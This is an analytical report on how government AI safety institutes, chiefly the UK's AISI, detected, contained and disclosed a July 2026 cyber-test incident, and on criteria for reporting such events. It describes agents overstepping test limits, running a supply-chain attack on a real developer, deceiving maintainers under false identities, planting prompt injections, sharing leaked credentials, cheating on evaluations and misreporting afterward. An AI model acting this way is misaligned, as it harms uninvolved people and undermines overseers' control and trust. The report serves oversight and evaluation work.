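# How government AI safety institutes disclose evaluation incidents and use outside reviewers such as METR

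## What government AI institutes test and who reviews them

Government AI institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or developing biological weapons, and tell ministers what they find. The first was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 one of its tests went wrong when AI agents attempting a hacking exercise acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) AISI published an account in August and said it intended to have METR, a US research nonprofit, conduct an independent review.

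An event like this is an evaluation incident, in which the model or the test set-up goes, or nearly goes, outside the intended limits during a test. AI companies have had them too. These incidents are awkward for a government institute because its job is to find such failures in other people's systems.

### The institutes and their powers

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce from April of that year. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two reasons for the state to do the testing. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality, and tests that touch on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. In February 2025 the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and ministers directed it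 to focus on risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

At the time, AISI's parent department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the government announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as part of the reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). AISI's security team detected the agents' activity six days after the announcement. AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

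AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release, according to its *About* page. Its researchers study how much models can help with cyberattacks and how well developers' safeguards work. They also study whether models behave as intended, and whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it.

The OECD describes AISI as the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The American institute dates from November 2023 and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to AISI's *Blog*. In a joint exercise on testing agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led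 the work on cybersecurity. Australia's institute signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to collaborate on testing practice and share research findings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods.

AISI is not a regulator. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye notes, and such institutes generally lack direct regulatory power, though All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that this varies by country. AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, so a company can refuse. In September 2026, shortly after AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic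 had withheld its latest model. In December 2026, the Prime Minister's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, still asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

An institute like AISI needs the continuing goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and this may affect how it reports what those models did.

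### How a cyber test works

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July test in enough detail to follow the procedure. The test starts with a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which testers place a target, such as a protected piece of data. AISI had built a new range and wanted to compare it with an existing one.

The testers then connect a model to tools to create an agent, and place it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the institute's other systems. They give it a written prompt describing the challenge and leave it to work. The agent explores the network, tries something, reads the result and tries again, over many steps. Security professionals train on similar exercises, called "capture the flag". The format suits measurement because an agent either produces the data or does not.

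A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A single run is weak evidence of a model's ability, because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges and collected 122 runs. More runs are needed when results vary more, and AISI has released a tool that keeps adding runs where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate has stabilized. AISI's researchers also found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes the capability they measure.

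Every run leaves a transcript of the agent's messages, commands and, where available, written reasoning. After the July incident, AISI's staff reviewed all the transcripts using automated scanning and expert reading. Transcripts are useful even when nothing has gone wrong, because a score doesn't show how the agent earned it. A week before the incident came to light, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who read a transcript after a run can learn that the agent did something harmful, but too late to prevent it.

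Two further choices in the July test, both deliberate, made an incident more likely. One was to switch off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous hacking requests. With the filters on, AISI could not easily tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it. Filters can also fail. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for breaking through the defences of the best-protected systems, so a model's underlying skill matters even if its public version refuses to help. But switching the filters off also removed a safeguard that might have blocked an attack on a real target.

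The other choice was to allow access to the open internet. A capable human attacker has it, and the agent needed to download tools for its task, so without it testers would probably underestimate what the model can do. But an agent with an open connection can reach real websites and people, so keeping the exercise inside the simulation depends largely on the agent's own understanding of where the task ends. The sandbox protects the institute's other systems but doesn't restrict a connection that the testers opened deliberately, which is why AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox in July.

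Together, the two choices give a model at its most capable, with its filters off, a route to the outside world. AISI says in its defence that both were common practice among evaluators and that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Testers can instead restrict a connection to what the task needs, and AISI already used finer network controls of this sort in its evaluations outside the cyber ranges. The disagreement between realism and caution depends mainly on how far a narrower connection would lower the scores, which testers could measure.

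### What can go wrong

Three different kinds of event can upset an evaluation, and they call for different responses.

AISI calls each distinct act an agent takes beyond its task an unsanctioned action. Such an action may affect nobody outside the test, or it may be directed at strangers, as in July. In both cases, the developer and anyone else who runs the same model with similar freedom have reason to want this evidence about the model.

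Testers may also set up an evaluation incorrectly. In some of the July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Many such mistakes will only make a score inaccurate. Testers can check for them in advance, and in early July 2026 AISI's engineers used advanced models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

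A run can have both a faulty set-up and an agent that oversteps. AISI says the misconfigured prompts do not fully explain what happened, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI may well be right, but an institute writing about its own incident has a reason to emphasize the model, just as the model's developer has a reason to emphasize the prompt. Readers of either account need evidence that separates the two causes.

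An outside attack can cause an incident without any AI system misbehaving. Evaluators are worth breaking into because they have access to unreleased models and companies' private information. The likely victims of a break-in are the companies whose secrets leak, whereas an agent that oversteps may harm members of the public who never knew a test was under way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some precautions. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see that model's output. Monitoring software checks for compromised accounts and escalates any alert left unresolved for twelve hours. METR also logs slips and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, and reviews them afterwards.

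### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit formed in 2022 by Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. It grew out of evaluation work at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. According to Business Standard, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent; more recently it had around 35 employees. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, based on how long a skilled person would need. It estimates that this length doubled about every seven months in the six years to 2025.

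METR's other main work is assessing the risks that particular models and companies pose. Its first pilots were informal. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments with AI companies, though it wanted them. It has since gained much more access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. In the same period, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing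 the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

METR also investigates incidents, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 assessments since March 2023. It marks 19 as partnerships with a company. The other three had no company involvement and cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the 22 assesses a government institute such as AISI.

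METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading ones and accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it does use large amounts of free computing that the companies provide. It depends on them more for access, since a company decides what METR's researchers may see and can ask for passages to stay private. METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out in November 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote afterward that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check (post carried in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

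METR has ties to governments too. It belongs to a consortium that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It also names AISI as a partner and a funder. That relationship does not disqualify METR from reviewing AISI, and when METR assesses companies, its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclosing any conflict it cannot remove. But readers of a review of AISI would want to know how much funding AISI gives METR, and whether the people who approve that funding also have a say over the review.

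### The decisions after an incident

When an institute discovers that a test has gone wrong, it faces a series of decisions, roughly in the order below. The early decisions constrain the later ones. For example, staff who wipe a machine to contain an incident may destroy evidence an investigator would need.

1. What to stop: the single run, the whole evaluation, or all work with the models involved.
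2. Whether the event is reportable, meaning that a law, a policy or a stated norm requires the institute to disclose it, and to whom.
3. Whom the agents affected, and how soon to tell them.
4. When to publish, and how much detail to give, when the detail that helps other testers may also help an attacker or expose a victim.
5. How to establish why it happened, including how much weight to put on an agent's written reasoning.
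6. Whether the same thing happened unnoticed in earlier tests, and what has to change before testing resumes.
7. Whether to let outsiders check the account, which records they may see, and who can remove passages from what they write.

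## Detecting and containing an incident: the British case of July 2026

AISI's agents began acting outside their exercise on 25 July 2026, but nobody at the institute noticed until the morning of 28 July. AISI then shut the tests down in about an hour. The three-day delay in noticing is more worrying than the response time, because the agents could act against strangers throughout it without anyone at AISI knowing.

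These dates come from AISI, which published a post and a longer technical report (INC-2026-07-28-01) on 4 August. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the start date as 26 July, a day later than AISI's date.

### The test and the count

The evaluation was the comparison of two cyber ranges described above, with internet access on and the classifiers off. Two of the seven models made nearly two-thirds of the 122 attempts. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one was Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company offers only by invitation for defensive security work. The other was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not name the other five.

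| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI gives the totals, the number of runs for the two named models, and the split of 17 actions to 2. The other figures follow by subtraction.

AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, and most of them came from one Mythos 5 agent pursuing one plan, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against using the figures to rank the two models, since AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions.

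### What the agents did

AISI sorts the most significant behaviour into four groups. The first three come mostly from the same Mythos 5 run, which lasted about 34 hours.

That agent was looking for a way through the range and searched the public internet for anything connected with it. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, it found a project whose name matched, by chance, a keyword from the range's fictional setting. A second coincidence led it to another developer. Neither developer had any connection to AISI. The agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, wait for an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network, and take control of a machine there. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software they already trust. The software had no actual link to the range, so a successful attack would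 have endangered the project's real users without bringing the agent any closer to solving its task.

It submitted the code as a proposed change to the project, bundled with a genuine bug fix. A maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, had to approve it.

AISI's second group covers the agent's attempts to get that approval by deceiving people. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and sent messages and files under false names. When a bystander warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used another of its identities to vouch for the code. A summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), shows that it timed this second message to make the support seem independent. The maintainer refused the change. AISI says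 it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

The third group covers instructions planted for other AI systems. Many programmers now let AI assistants read bug reports and suggest fixes. The agent hid instructions in public text where it expected such assistants to find and follow them. This attack, called prompt injection, gets an AI system to treat someone else's text as an order.

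The fourth group involved other runs. AISI had put its agents in separate environments, but they all had access to the public internet, and some of them found one another there. A Mythos 5 agent publicly posted a login credential for its GitHub account. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used it, and the Mythos 5 agent left written guidance on how to share the account. iTnews reports that the agent leaked the credential so that others on the same test could reuse it, whereas The Hacker News connects the leak with the agent's own use of GitHub to control its attack and describes the guidance as a response to the others' arrival.

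Whatever its purpose, the sharing made the affected scores less meaningful, since runs that draw on one another's material are no longer separate attempts. It also made the incident harder to contain, because stopping one agent would have left others with the same credential.

The GPT-5.6 Sol run looks different from the main Mythos 5 run. According to iTnews, its agent registered with six outside internet services and used them to expose attack tools to the public internet. The tools were aimed at a machine inside the range that the agent was supposed to attack, and the attempt failed because of a technical detail. Four Mythos 5 runs also exposed tools in this way. Such actions exceed the scope of a test and misuse other companies' services, but they are less serious than a campaign to mislead a volunteer programmer, a difference that a count of 19 does not show.

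### The alert and the first hour

AISI's security monitoring raised an alert at 10:56 on 28 July, according to *AI agents met on the real internet* in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business. It had detected data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that conceals where internet traffic comes from. The agent in the main run had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions.

Detection therefore depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous route. Tor traffic stands out on almost any organisation's network. Ordinary web traffic to GitHub probably would not have stood out on a system where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so an agent that used only GitHub might have gone on for longer. The monitoring was also general-purpose security for AISI's systems, so it could detect unusual outgoing traffic but not whether an agent had strayed from its task.

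Strange traffic can be part of a hacking test, so someone still had to work out what this traffic meant. The team running the evaluation started reading the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious change on the public project. To do this, they needed immediate access to the transcript and enough knowledge of the range to see that the project was outside it. A security team working alone, or a team that received its transcripts only at the end of a test, would probably have taken longer.

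AISI then declared a security incident based on what it had found in one run, before it knew how many others were involved. That seems right. If the alarm had been false, AISI would have lost some hours of testing, whereas waiting for a full picture would have left the agents interacting with real people for longer.

Declaring an incident gave AISI's staff grounds to stop more than the one run. Within an hour of the alert, they had halted all related evaluations, terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. Stopping all the runs mattered because agents in several of them were sharing an account, though the staff may not have known this yet.

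AISI also disabled internal access to its most capable models. *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, from Pinsent Masons' news service Out-Law, says this happened later the same day and applied to all users. AISI briefed the authorities that day too, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence body. Until AISI knew whether the range, the prompt or the model had caused the incident, any colleague who started a similar test risked a repeat, though cutting off every user also interrupted unrelated work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the highest-risk cyber tests stayed paused for about two months.

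AISI could stop its agents within the hour, but it needed GitHub's help to remove the false accounts and planted code the agents had left on the site. In AISI's account, "contained" means that the agents could do nothing further.

Finally, staff reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs over the following hours and days to find out what else had happened. The alert had come from one testing system, but the review found the problem in ten runs. If AISI had investigated only the run behind the alert, it would have missed the shared account and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's actions. The review was limited because AISI had only summaries of the agents' reasoning, supplied through the developers' systems, rather than the original text. According to The Hacker News, AISI cautioned that these summaries may not faithfully reflect what an agent was considering.

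### What would have caught it sooner

AISI's answer is to monitor evaluations as they run. Its security team found the traffic after the fact, and AISI accepts that a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour earlier. The sequence lasted 34 hours, so even a person reading a summary of each run every few hours would have had several chances to see an agent inventing identities.

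Automatic blocking is harder. According to The Hacker News, AISI concedes that permitted and forbidden behaviour in a cyber test both look like hacking, so a monitor that looks for malicious activity will flag both. Where an action is directed may be a better signal. A monitor can detect that an agent is about to open an account with an outside company or send a message to a person without having to determine whether its code is malicious. In most tests of this kind, either action would justify pausing the run and asking a member of staff.

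Network restrictions could have prevented some of the behaviour without any monitor. AISI had considered limiting agents to a list of approved internet addresses, but the work had been in a backlog since April while staff prioritised building harder ranges. Such a list would probably have stopped the agents from using the file-transfer and connection services, but it might not have stopped the attack on the public project. Programmers commonly download tools from GitHub, so testers could easily have approved the whole site. The agent would then have kept its main route unless they had also blocked it from posting there.

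People outside AISI saw signs of trouble while the agents were still active. The bystander publicly called the code malware, and the agent, which was still running, argued back. GitHub suspended accounts that the agents were using, and Herald Business reports that one agent then appealed against the suspension while posing as a human. The accounts had invented names, so neither the bystander nor GitHub could easily have known that a British government institute was responsible. They could have alerted AISI only if its test traffic had been recognisable and they had known whom to contact. Labelling the traffic would make the tests less realistic, and an agent using Tor would hide the label anyway, so labelling could only supplement AISI's own monitoring.

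### AISI's first account of the causes

AISI says that, fundamentally, the agent did all this to complete its task. AISI's post lists four contributing factors. According to Out-Law, the technical report lists five possible ones, including the disabled cyber classifiers. The August report is best read as a first step in understanding the causes, which is how AISI (2026) described it in October.

Persistence comes first on the list. An agent with a difficult objective keeps trying routes, including some that its operators did not intend, and AISI says that deception emerged here as a by-product. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. This account is plausible, but it describes the behaviour more than it explains it. Mythos 5 was presumably equally persistent in all 43 of its runs, yet AISI found no unsanctioned action in 34 of them. Something else must have made the difference,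 perhaps the prompt or what the agent happened to find in its searches.

The misconfigured prompts are an obvious possible cause of the agents' overstepping. AISI thinks there is good reason to expect that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, and these prompts made the task look impossible within its limits. A person given a job with no permitted solution may also start to wonder which rules are serious. AISI cautions that agents also overstepped in some runs with adequate instructions, but the weight of that caveat depends on which actions those runs contained. The misconfiguration might explain a good deal if they contained only the lesser actions, but it explains little of the most serious behaviour if the main run had a correct prompt.

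AISI's third factor is open internet access combined with a lack of purpose-built monitoring. AISI did not anticipate that an agent would use the access to act against people, and it was still relying on a risk judgement it had made with weaker models. Such a decision is easy to leave alone because the configuration stays the same, nobody has noticed it causing trouble, and models become too capable for it gradually.

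AISI did have reasons to look again, though. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a cyber test. AISI's own report of cheating in its cyber evaluations came out at about the same time. Four days gave AISI little time to change its procedures, and its staff may not have seen the resemblance to a test with an open connection, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment. The delay to the network controls, pending since April, is harder to excuse. Somebody had already seen the need for them, and AISI chose to spend the time measuring stronger hacking ability.

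The remaining factor in the post is that nobody told the agent not to exploit its internet access or manipulate people. AISI explains that it had not been clear such instructions were necessary for models with alignment training, which developers use to make a model follow its instructions and avoid harm. Adding the instruction would have taken almost no effort, but it would not have been a dependable safeguard. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later simulations at AISI, the model occasionally attacked despite an explicit written warning in its notes.

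It is hard to tell how much the disabled classifiers would have helped if they had been on. They might have blocked some of the malicious code, but much of what the agent did was open accounts and write persuasive messages, and a filter against hacking requests might not have stopped a false endorsement.

AISI left open how far the agent knew that its targets were real. In August it called the evidence mixed, which was fair given that it had only summaries of the agent's reasoning. In those summaries, the agent at one stage ruled out a different attack because it would cause real harm. Herald Business reports that it also considered whether the whole internet might be part of the simulation. Shortly before submitting the malicious code, the agent judged it more likely that "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Even so, it seems to have treated the two developers as characters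 in the exercise.

Most of these factors were under AISI's control, and AISI acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given open internet access and with the filters off. The set-up does make some sort of attack unsurprising, but it is less clear that it made the deception predictable, since AISI had used such conditions before without observing anything like it. However, AISI had no monitoring built to spot such behaviour in those earlier tests, so its surprise is limited evidence that the behaviour was new.

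### Why AISI says it was not a sandbox escape

AISI says that no model escaped its sandbox, which in this test consisted of virtual machines (simulated computers). The agents often explored this environment, as agents tend to, but AISI found that none tried to break out of it or attack the institute. They reached the internet through a connection the testers had given them.

On these facts AISI is right, and the distinction is useful because other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed environment. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, a misconfiguration left a connection open. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains that the model's prompt had told it that it had no internet access. OpenAI therefore had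 to fix a flaw and strengthen a barrier, Anthropic had to check that the barrier it thought it had was really there, and AISI had to reconsider a policy.

The absence of a sandbox escape does little to excuse AISI, however, because the containment protected AISI's own systems but hardly protected anyone else's. Willison writes that the lack of network sandboxing surprised him most. The July incident did not require the skill to defeat a barrier, as an escape would have, so a less capable model with the same freedom might do similar things, if perhaps less persuasively.

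### What limited the damage

The most important obstacle was the maintainer, who read the code and refused the change despite a false endorsement and direct pressure. According to The Hacker News, approving the change would have compromised anyone developing the software and, later, anyone who downloaded the finished installers.

A member of the public also helped. This person came across the planted instructions, suspected the code and ran it in an isolated environment made for the purpose, which kept the agent away from anything valuable. The agent could briefly run commands in that environment, and it set up a program there to collect login credentials, but it never retrieved anything from it. The person then warned the maintainer.

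GitHub's routine precautions also helped somewhat. The site holds automated checks on code from first-time contributors until someone approves them, so the checks on the agent's change never ran. In another run, an agent spread malicious code across 145 repositories, and the code ran in at least 53 of the temporary computing environments that GitHub uses for automated updates. Herald Business reports the 53 as repositories, not environments. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped these environments, and The Hacker News notes that GitHub expects outside code to run there.

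The agents' mistakes contributed. The main plan depended on a connection that did not exist, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agent set up its attack incorrectly. A more capable agent would make fewer such errors, though it might also be better at recognising that the developers had nothing to do with its task.

AISI provided none of these protections. Its intervention ended the activity, but by then the agent had argued with the bystander and tried to persuade the maintainers. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

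AISI says its investigation has not identified any resulting real-world harm, but also that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances. The maintainers received deceptive messages from a government test they had not agreed to join, and the agent could briefly access a stranger's computing environment. AISI evidently does not count these as harm. The AI Incident Database repeats AISI's finding in its description of the case but lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as the parties allegedly harmed.

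## Deciding whether an event should be reported

AISI published the July incident although it had found no resulting harm, so it did not treat harm as a requirement for publication. It explained that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention", and that it wanted others to learn from its experience. Both are good reasons to publish, but readers can't infer from them which events AISI would leave unpublished. An institute that decides case by case may, without any bad faith, find it easier to publish events that reflect mainly on a company's model than events that reflect mainly on its own engineering.

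If an institute stated its test for deciding whether to report an event, outsiders could check its decision. The test would also have to specify who should be told, because an event too minor for a public report may still be worth reporting to the model's developer or a regulator.

### Three events that AISI did not call incidents

As of late October 2026, only one post on AISI's blog had "incident report" in its title. AISI described three other kinds of events in its published research results.

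The most common kind of event is cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines it as an agent going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An action can count as cheating even if the agent did not intend to deceive. AISI used a second language model to read the record of each run and flag cheating. Because this model may miss cases, AISI treats the resulting figures as minimums. Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked a machine that was not their target, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

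All five models in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Together these figures imply that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in about 67 runs. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter as well as raw ability.

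An institute can't rely on an agent's own account when it decides whether something reportable has happened. When AISI asked the models afterwards about their conduct, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

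The same post describes a more serious event. AISI had misconfigured a cyber test so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an external service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. The post doesn't name the model or give the date.

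The third event was a fault in the test itself. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* quotes the report's caveat that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials. AISI kept internet access off throughout and said it would correct later versions of the range.

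### Five possible tests

Actual harm is the easiest test to defend. People who have suffered a loss have the strongest claim to know about it, and a regulator that hears only about harm will not receive too many reports to handle. But whether an event passes the test depends heavily on luck. The July event did not pass because the maintainer refused to approve the malicious code. If the maintainer had approved it, the event would have passed, although the agent's behavior up to that point would have been the same. The result also depends on how hard the institute looks for harm and what it counts as harm, and AISI evidently did not count the deception of volunteers.

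Contact with a real third party is a better measure of what an institute owes to outsiders. Third parties did not agree to take part, and they may need to remove something or warn their users. An institute can also check for contact fairly objectively from network records. But a test that counted all contact would flag almost every run with internet access, because agents routinely download tools from public sites. The test is workable if it covers only unsanctioned actions that send something to a person or change something on another organisation's system. Even then, it would miss an agent that broke through the institute's own defences and went no further.

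A crossed boundary, whatever its effect, is more informative about the model. An agent that ignores a rule in a harmless setting may ignore one elsewhere, and its developer needs to know. But requiring a separate public report for every crossed boundary would be impractical. AISI's cheating analysis alone would have produced dozens of reports for GPT-5.4, most of them about an agent looking for an answer it was supposed to work out.

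An action also counts as a violation only if there was a boundary against it. In July nobody had told the agents not to exploit their internet access or manipulate people, but AISI classed those actions as unsanctioned because they fell outside the scope of the exercise. That was reasonable, but a less candid institute could write loose instructions and then report very few violations. Some of the models in the cheating analysis described their actions as permitted, and AISI acknowledges that they may have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed.

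AISI explained its July disclosure partly by the behaviour's novelty. Other testers can't easily prepare for behaviour that nobody has described, so the first report of it is more useful than later ones. But a second attack of the same kind would not count as novel, even if it were more skilful and came closer to succeeding. By September 2026, AISI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The behaviour was no longer new, which arguably made it more worrying. Whether behaviour seems new also depends on how closely anyone was watching for it before.

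Near misses may have the same causes as harmful incidents, and an institute can learn from them before anyone is harmed. It is hard to decide how close to harm an event must come before it should be reported. A useful distinction is whether a protection the institute had planned prevented the harm, or something outside its control did. Reporting every crude attack that a firewall blocks would be pointless, but in July the outcome depended on strangers who happened to be careful. The earlier alert is harder to classify. AISI's defences worked as designed, but AISI then strengthened them, which suggests that it was not entirely comfortable with the margin of safety.

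### How the tests sort the four cases

| Test | July 2026 incident | Earlier alert | Prohibited shortcuts inside a range | Zero Energy router fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | No, by AISI's account | No | No | No |
| Contact with a real third party | Yes: developers, GitHub and others | Yes, but AISI mentions only an external service | No | No |
| Crossed boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: the intended barrier did not work |
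| Behaviour not seen before | Yes, according to AISI | Partly: others had reported attacks on test infrastructure | No | Not the fault, though AISI saw new problem-solving |
| Near miss | Yes | Yes, on AISI's description | Usually not | No clear route to outside harm |
| How AISI published it | As an incident, with its own technical report | As an example in a research post | As statistics in the same post | As a limitation of a research result |

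The harm test excludes all four cases. The boundary test includes the July incident and the alert, but also many trivial shortcuts. Zero Energy shows a different weakness in the novelty test. According to Help Net Security, AISI said that the models formed hypotheses and built their own tools, a kind of problem-solving that none of its earlier ranges had produced. A novelty test would therefore have selected an impressive result and missed the faulty router.

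AISI seems right to have treated the shortcuts and the router fault as research matters. Readers of a capability score need to know how often models cheat, and that information belongs beside the score. AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the results. The router fault also needs to be disclosed prominently beside the result it affects. The two Astra models together succeeded in all 23 of their uninterrupted runs, and a reader who sees only that success rate might conclude that they had broken in from outside every time.

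The alert is the doubtful case. Like the July incident, it involved a misconfigured task, an open internet connection and an agent that kept going until it was using somebody else's service. In July, though, the misconfiguration affected only some of the runs and made the task look impossible when it was not. AISI's published response was to make its own systems more secure. That dealt with the attack it had seen, but an agent with the same connection could still act against other people. If AISI had handled the alert as an incident in its own right, someone might have asked what else such an agent could reach. Without a date for the alert, we cannot tell how much time AISI had to draw the wider lesson before July.

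Combining several tests would work better than using any one alone. An institute could publish a separate report whenever an agent's unsanctioned action reached a person or system outside the institute or got past one of the institute's security barriers, even if the action achieved nothing. It could publish totals for lesser violations and describe set-up faults alongside the results they affect. Deliberate experiments would need an exemption. AISI's September simulations of supply-chain attacks, for example, reproduced some of the July behaviour on purpose and without real targets, so they were not accidents.

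One objection to a low reporting threshold is that an institute using it will look careless beside one that reports nothing. It would help to publish the total number of runs alongside the number of events, as AISI did when it reported ten affected runs out of 122. But an institute that doesn't read its transcripts will still have a cleaner record.

### METR's broader criterion

METR has used a much wider definition to collect cases from AI companies. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 events in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a May 2026 assessment of four AI companies. An event can qualify even if it caused no harm, had no outside target and involved no new behaviour.

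Under that definition, the July incident and the earlier alert would both count. A shortcut would also count if the agent knew the user did not want it. The testers' misconfigured router would not by itself make the Zero Energy fault count.

METR avoids some of the flood of reports by grading each event on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within its task, at higher levels it evades routine monitoring, and at the highest it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then scores each event within its level. Of the 44 events, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent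 took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

The sources of the 44 events are at least as interesting as the total:

- METR's own capability tests of models that the companies shared supplied 18. METR had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept the most interesting after a quick, informal review.
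- Public documents supplied 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post.
- The companies taking part in the assessment supplied two, both anonymously.

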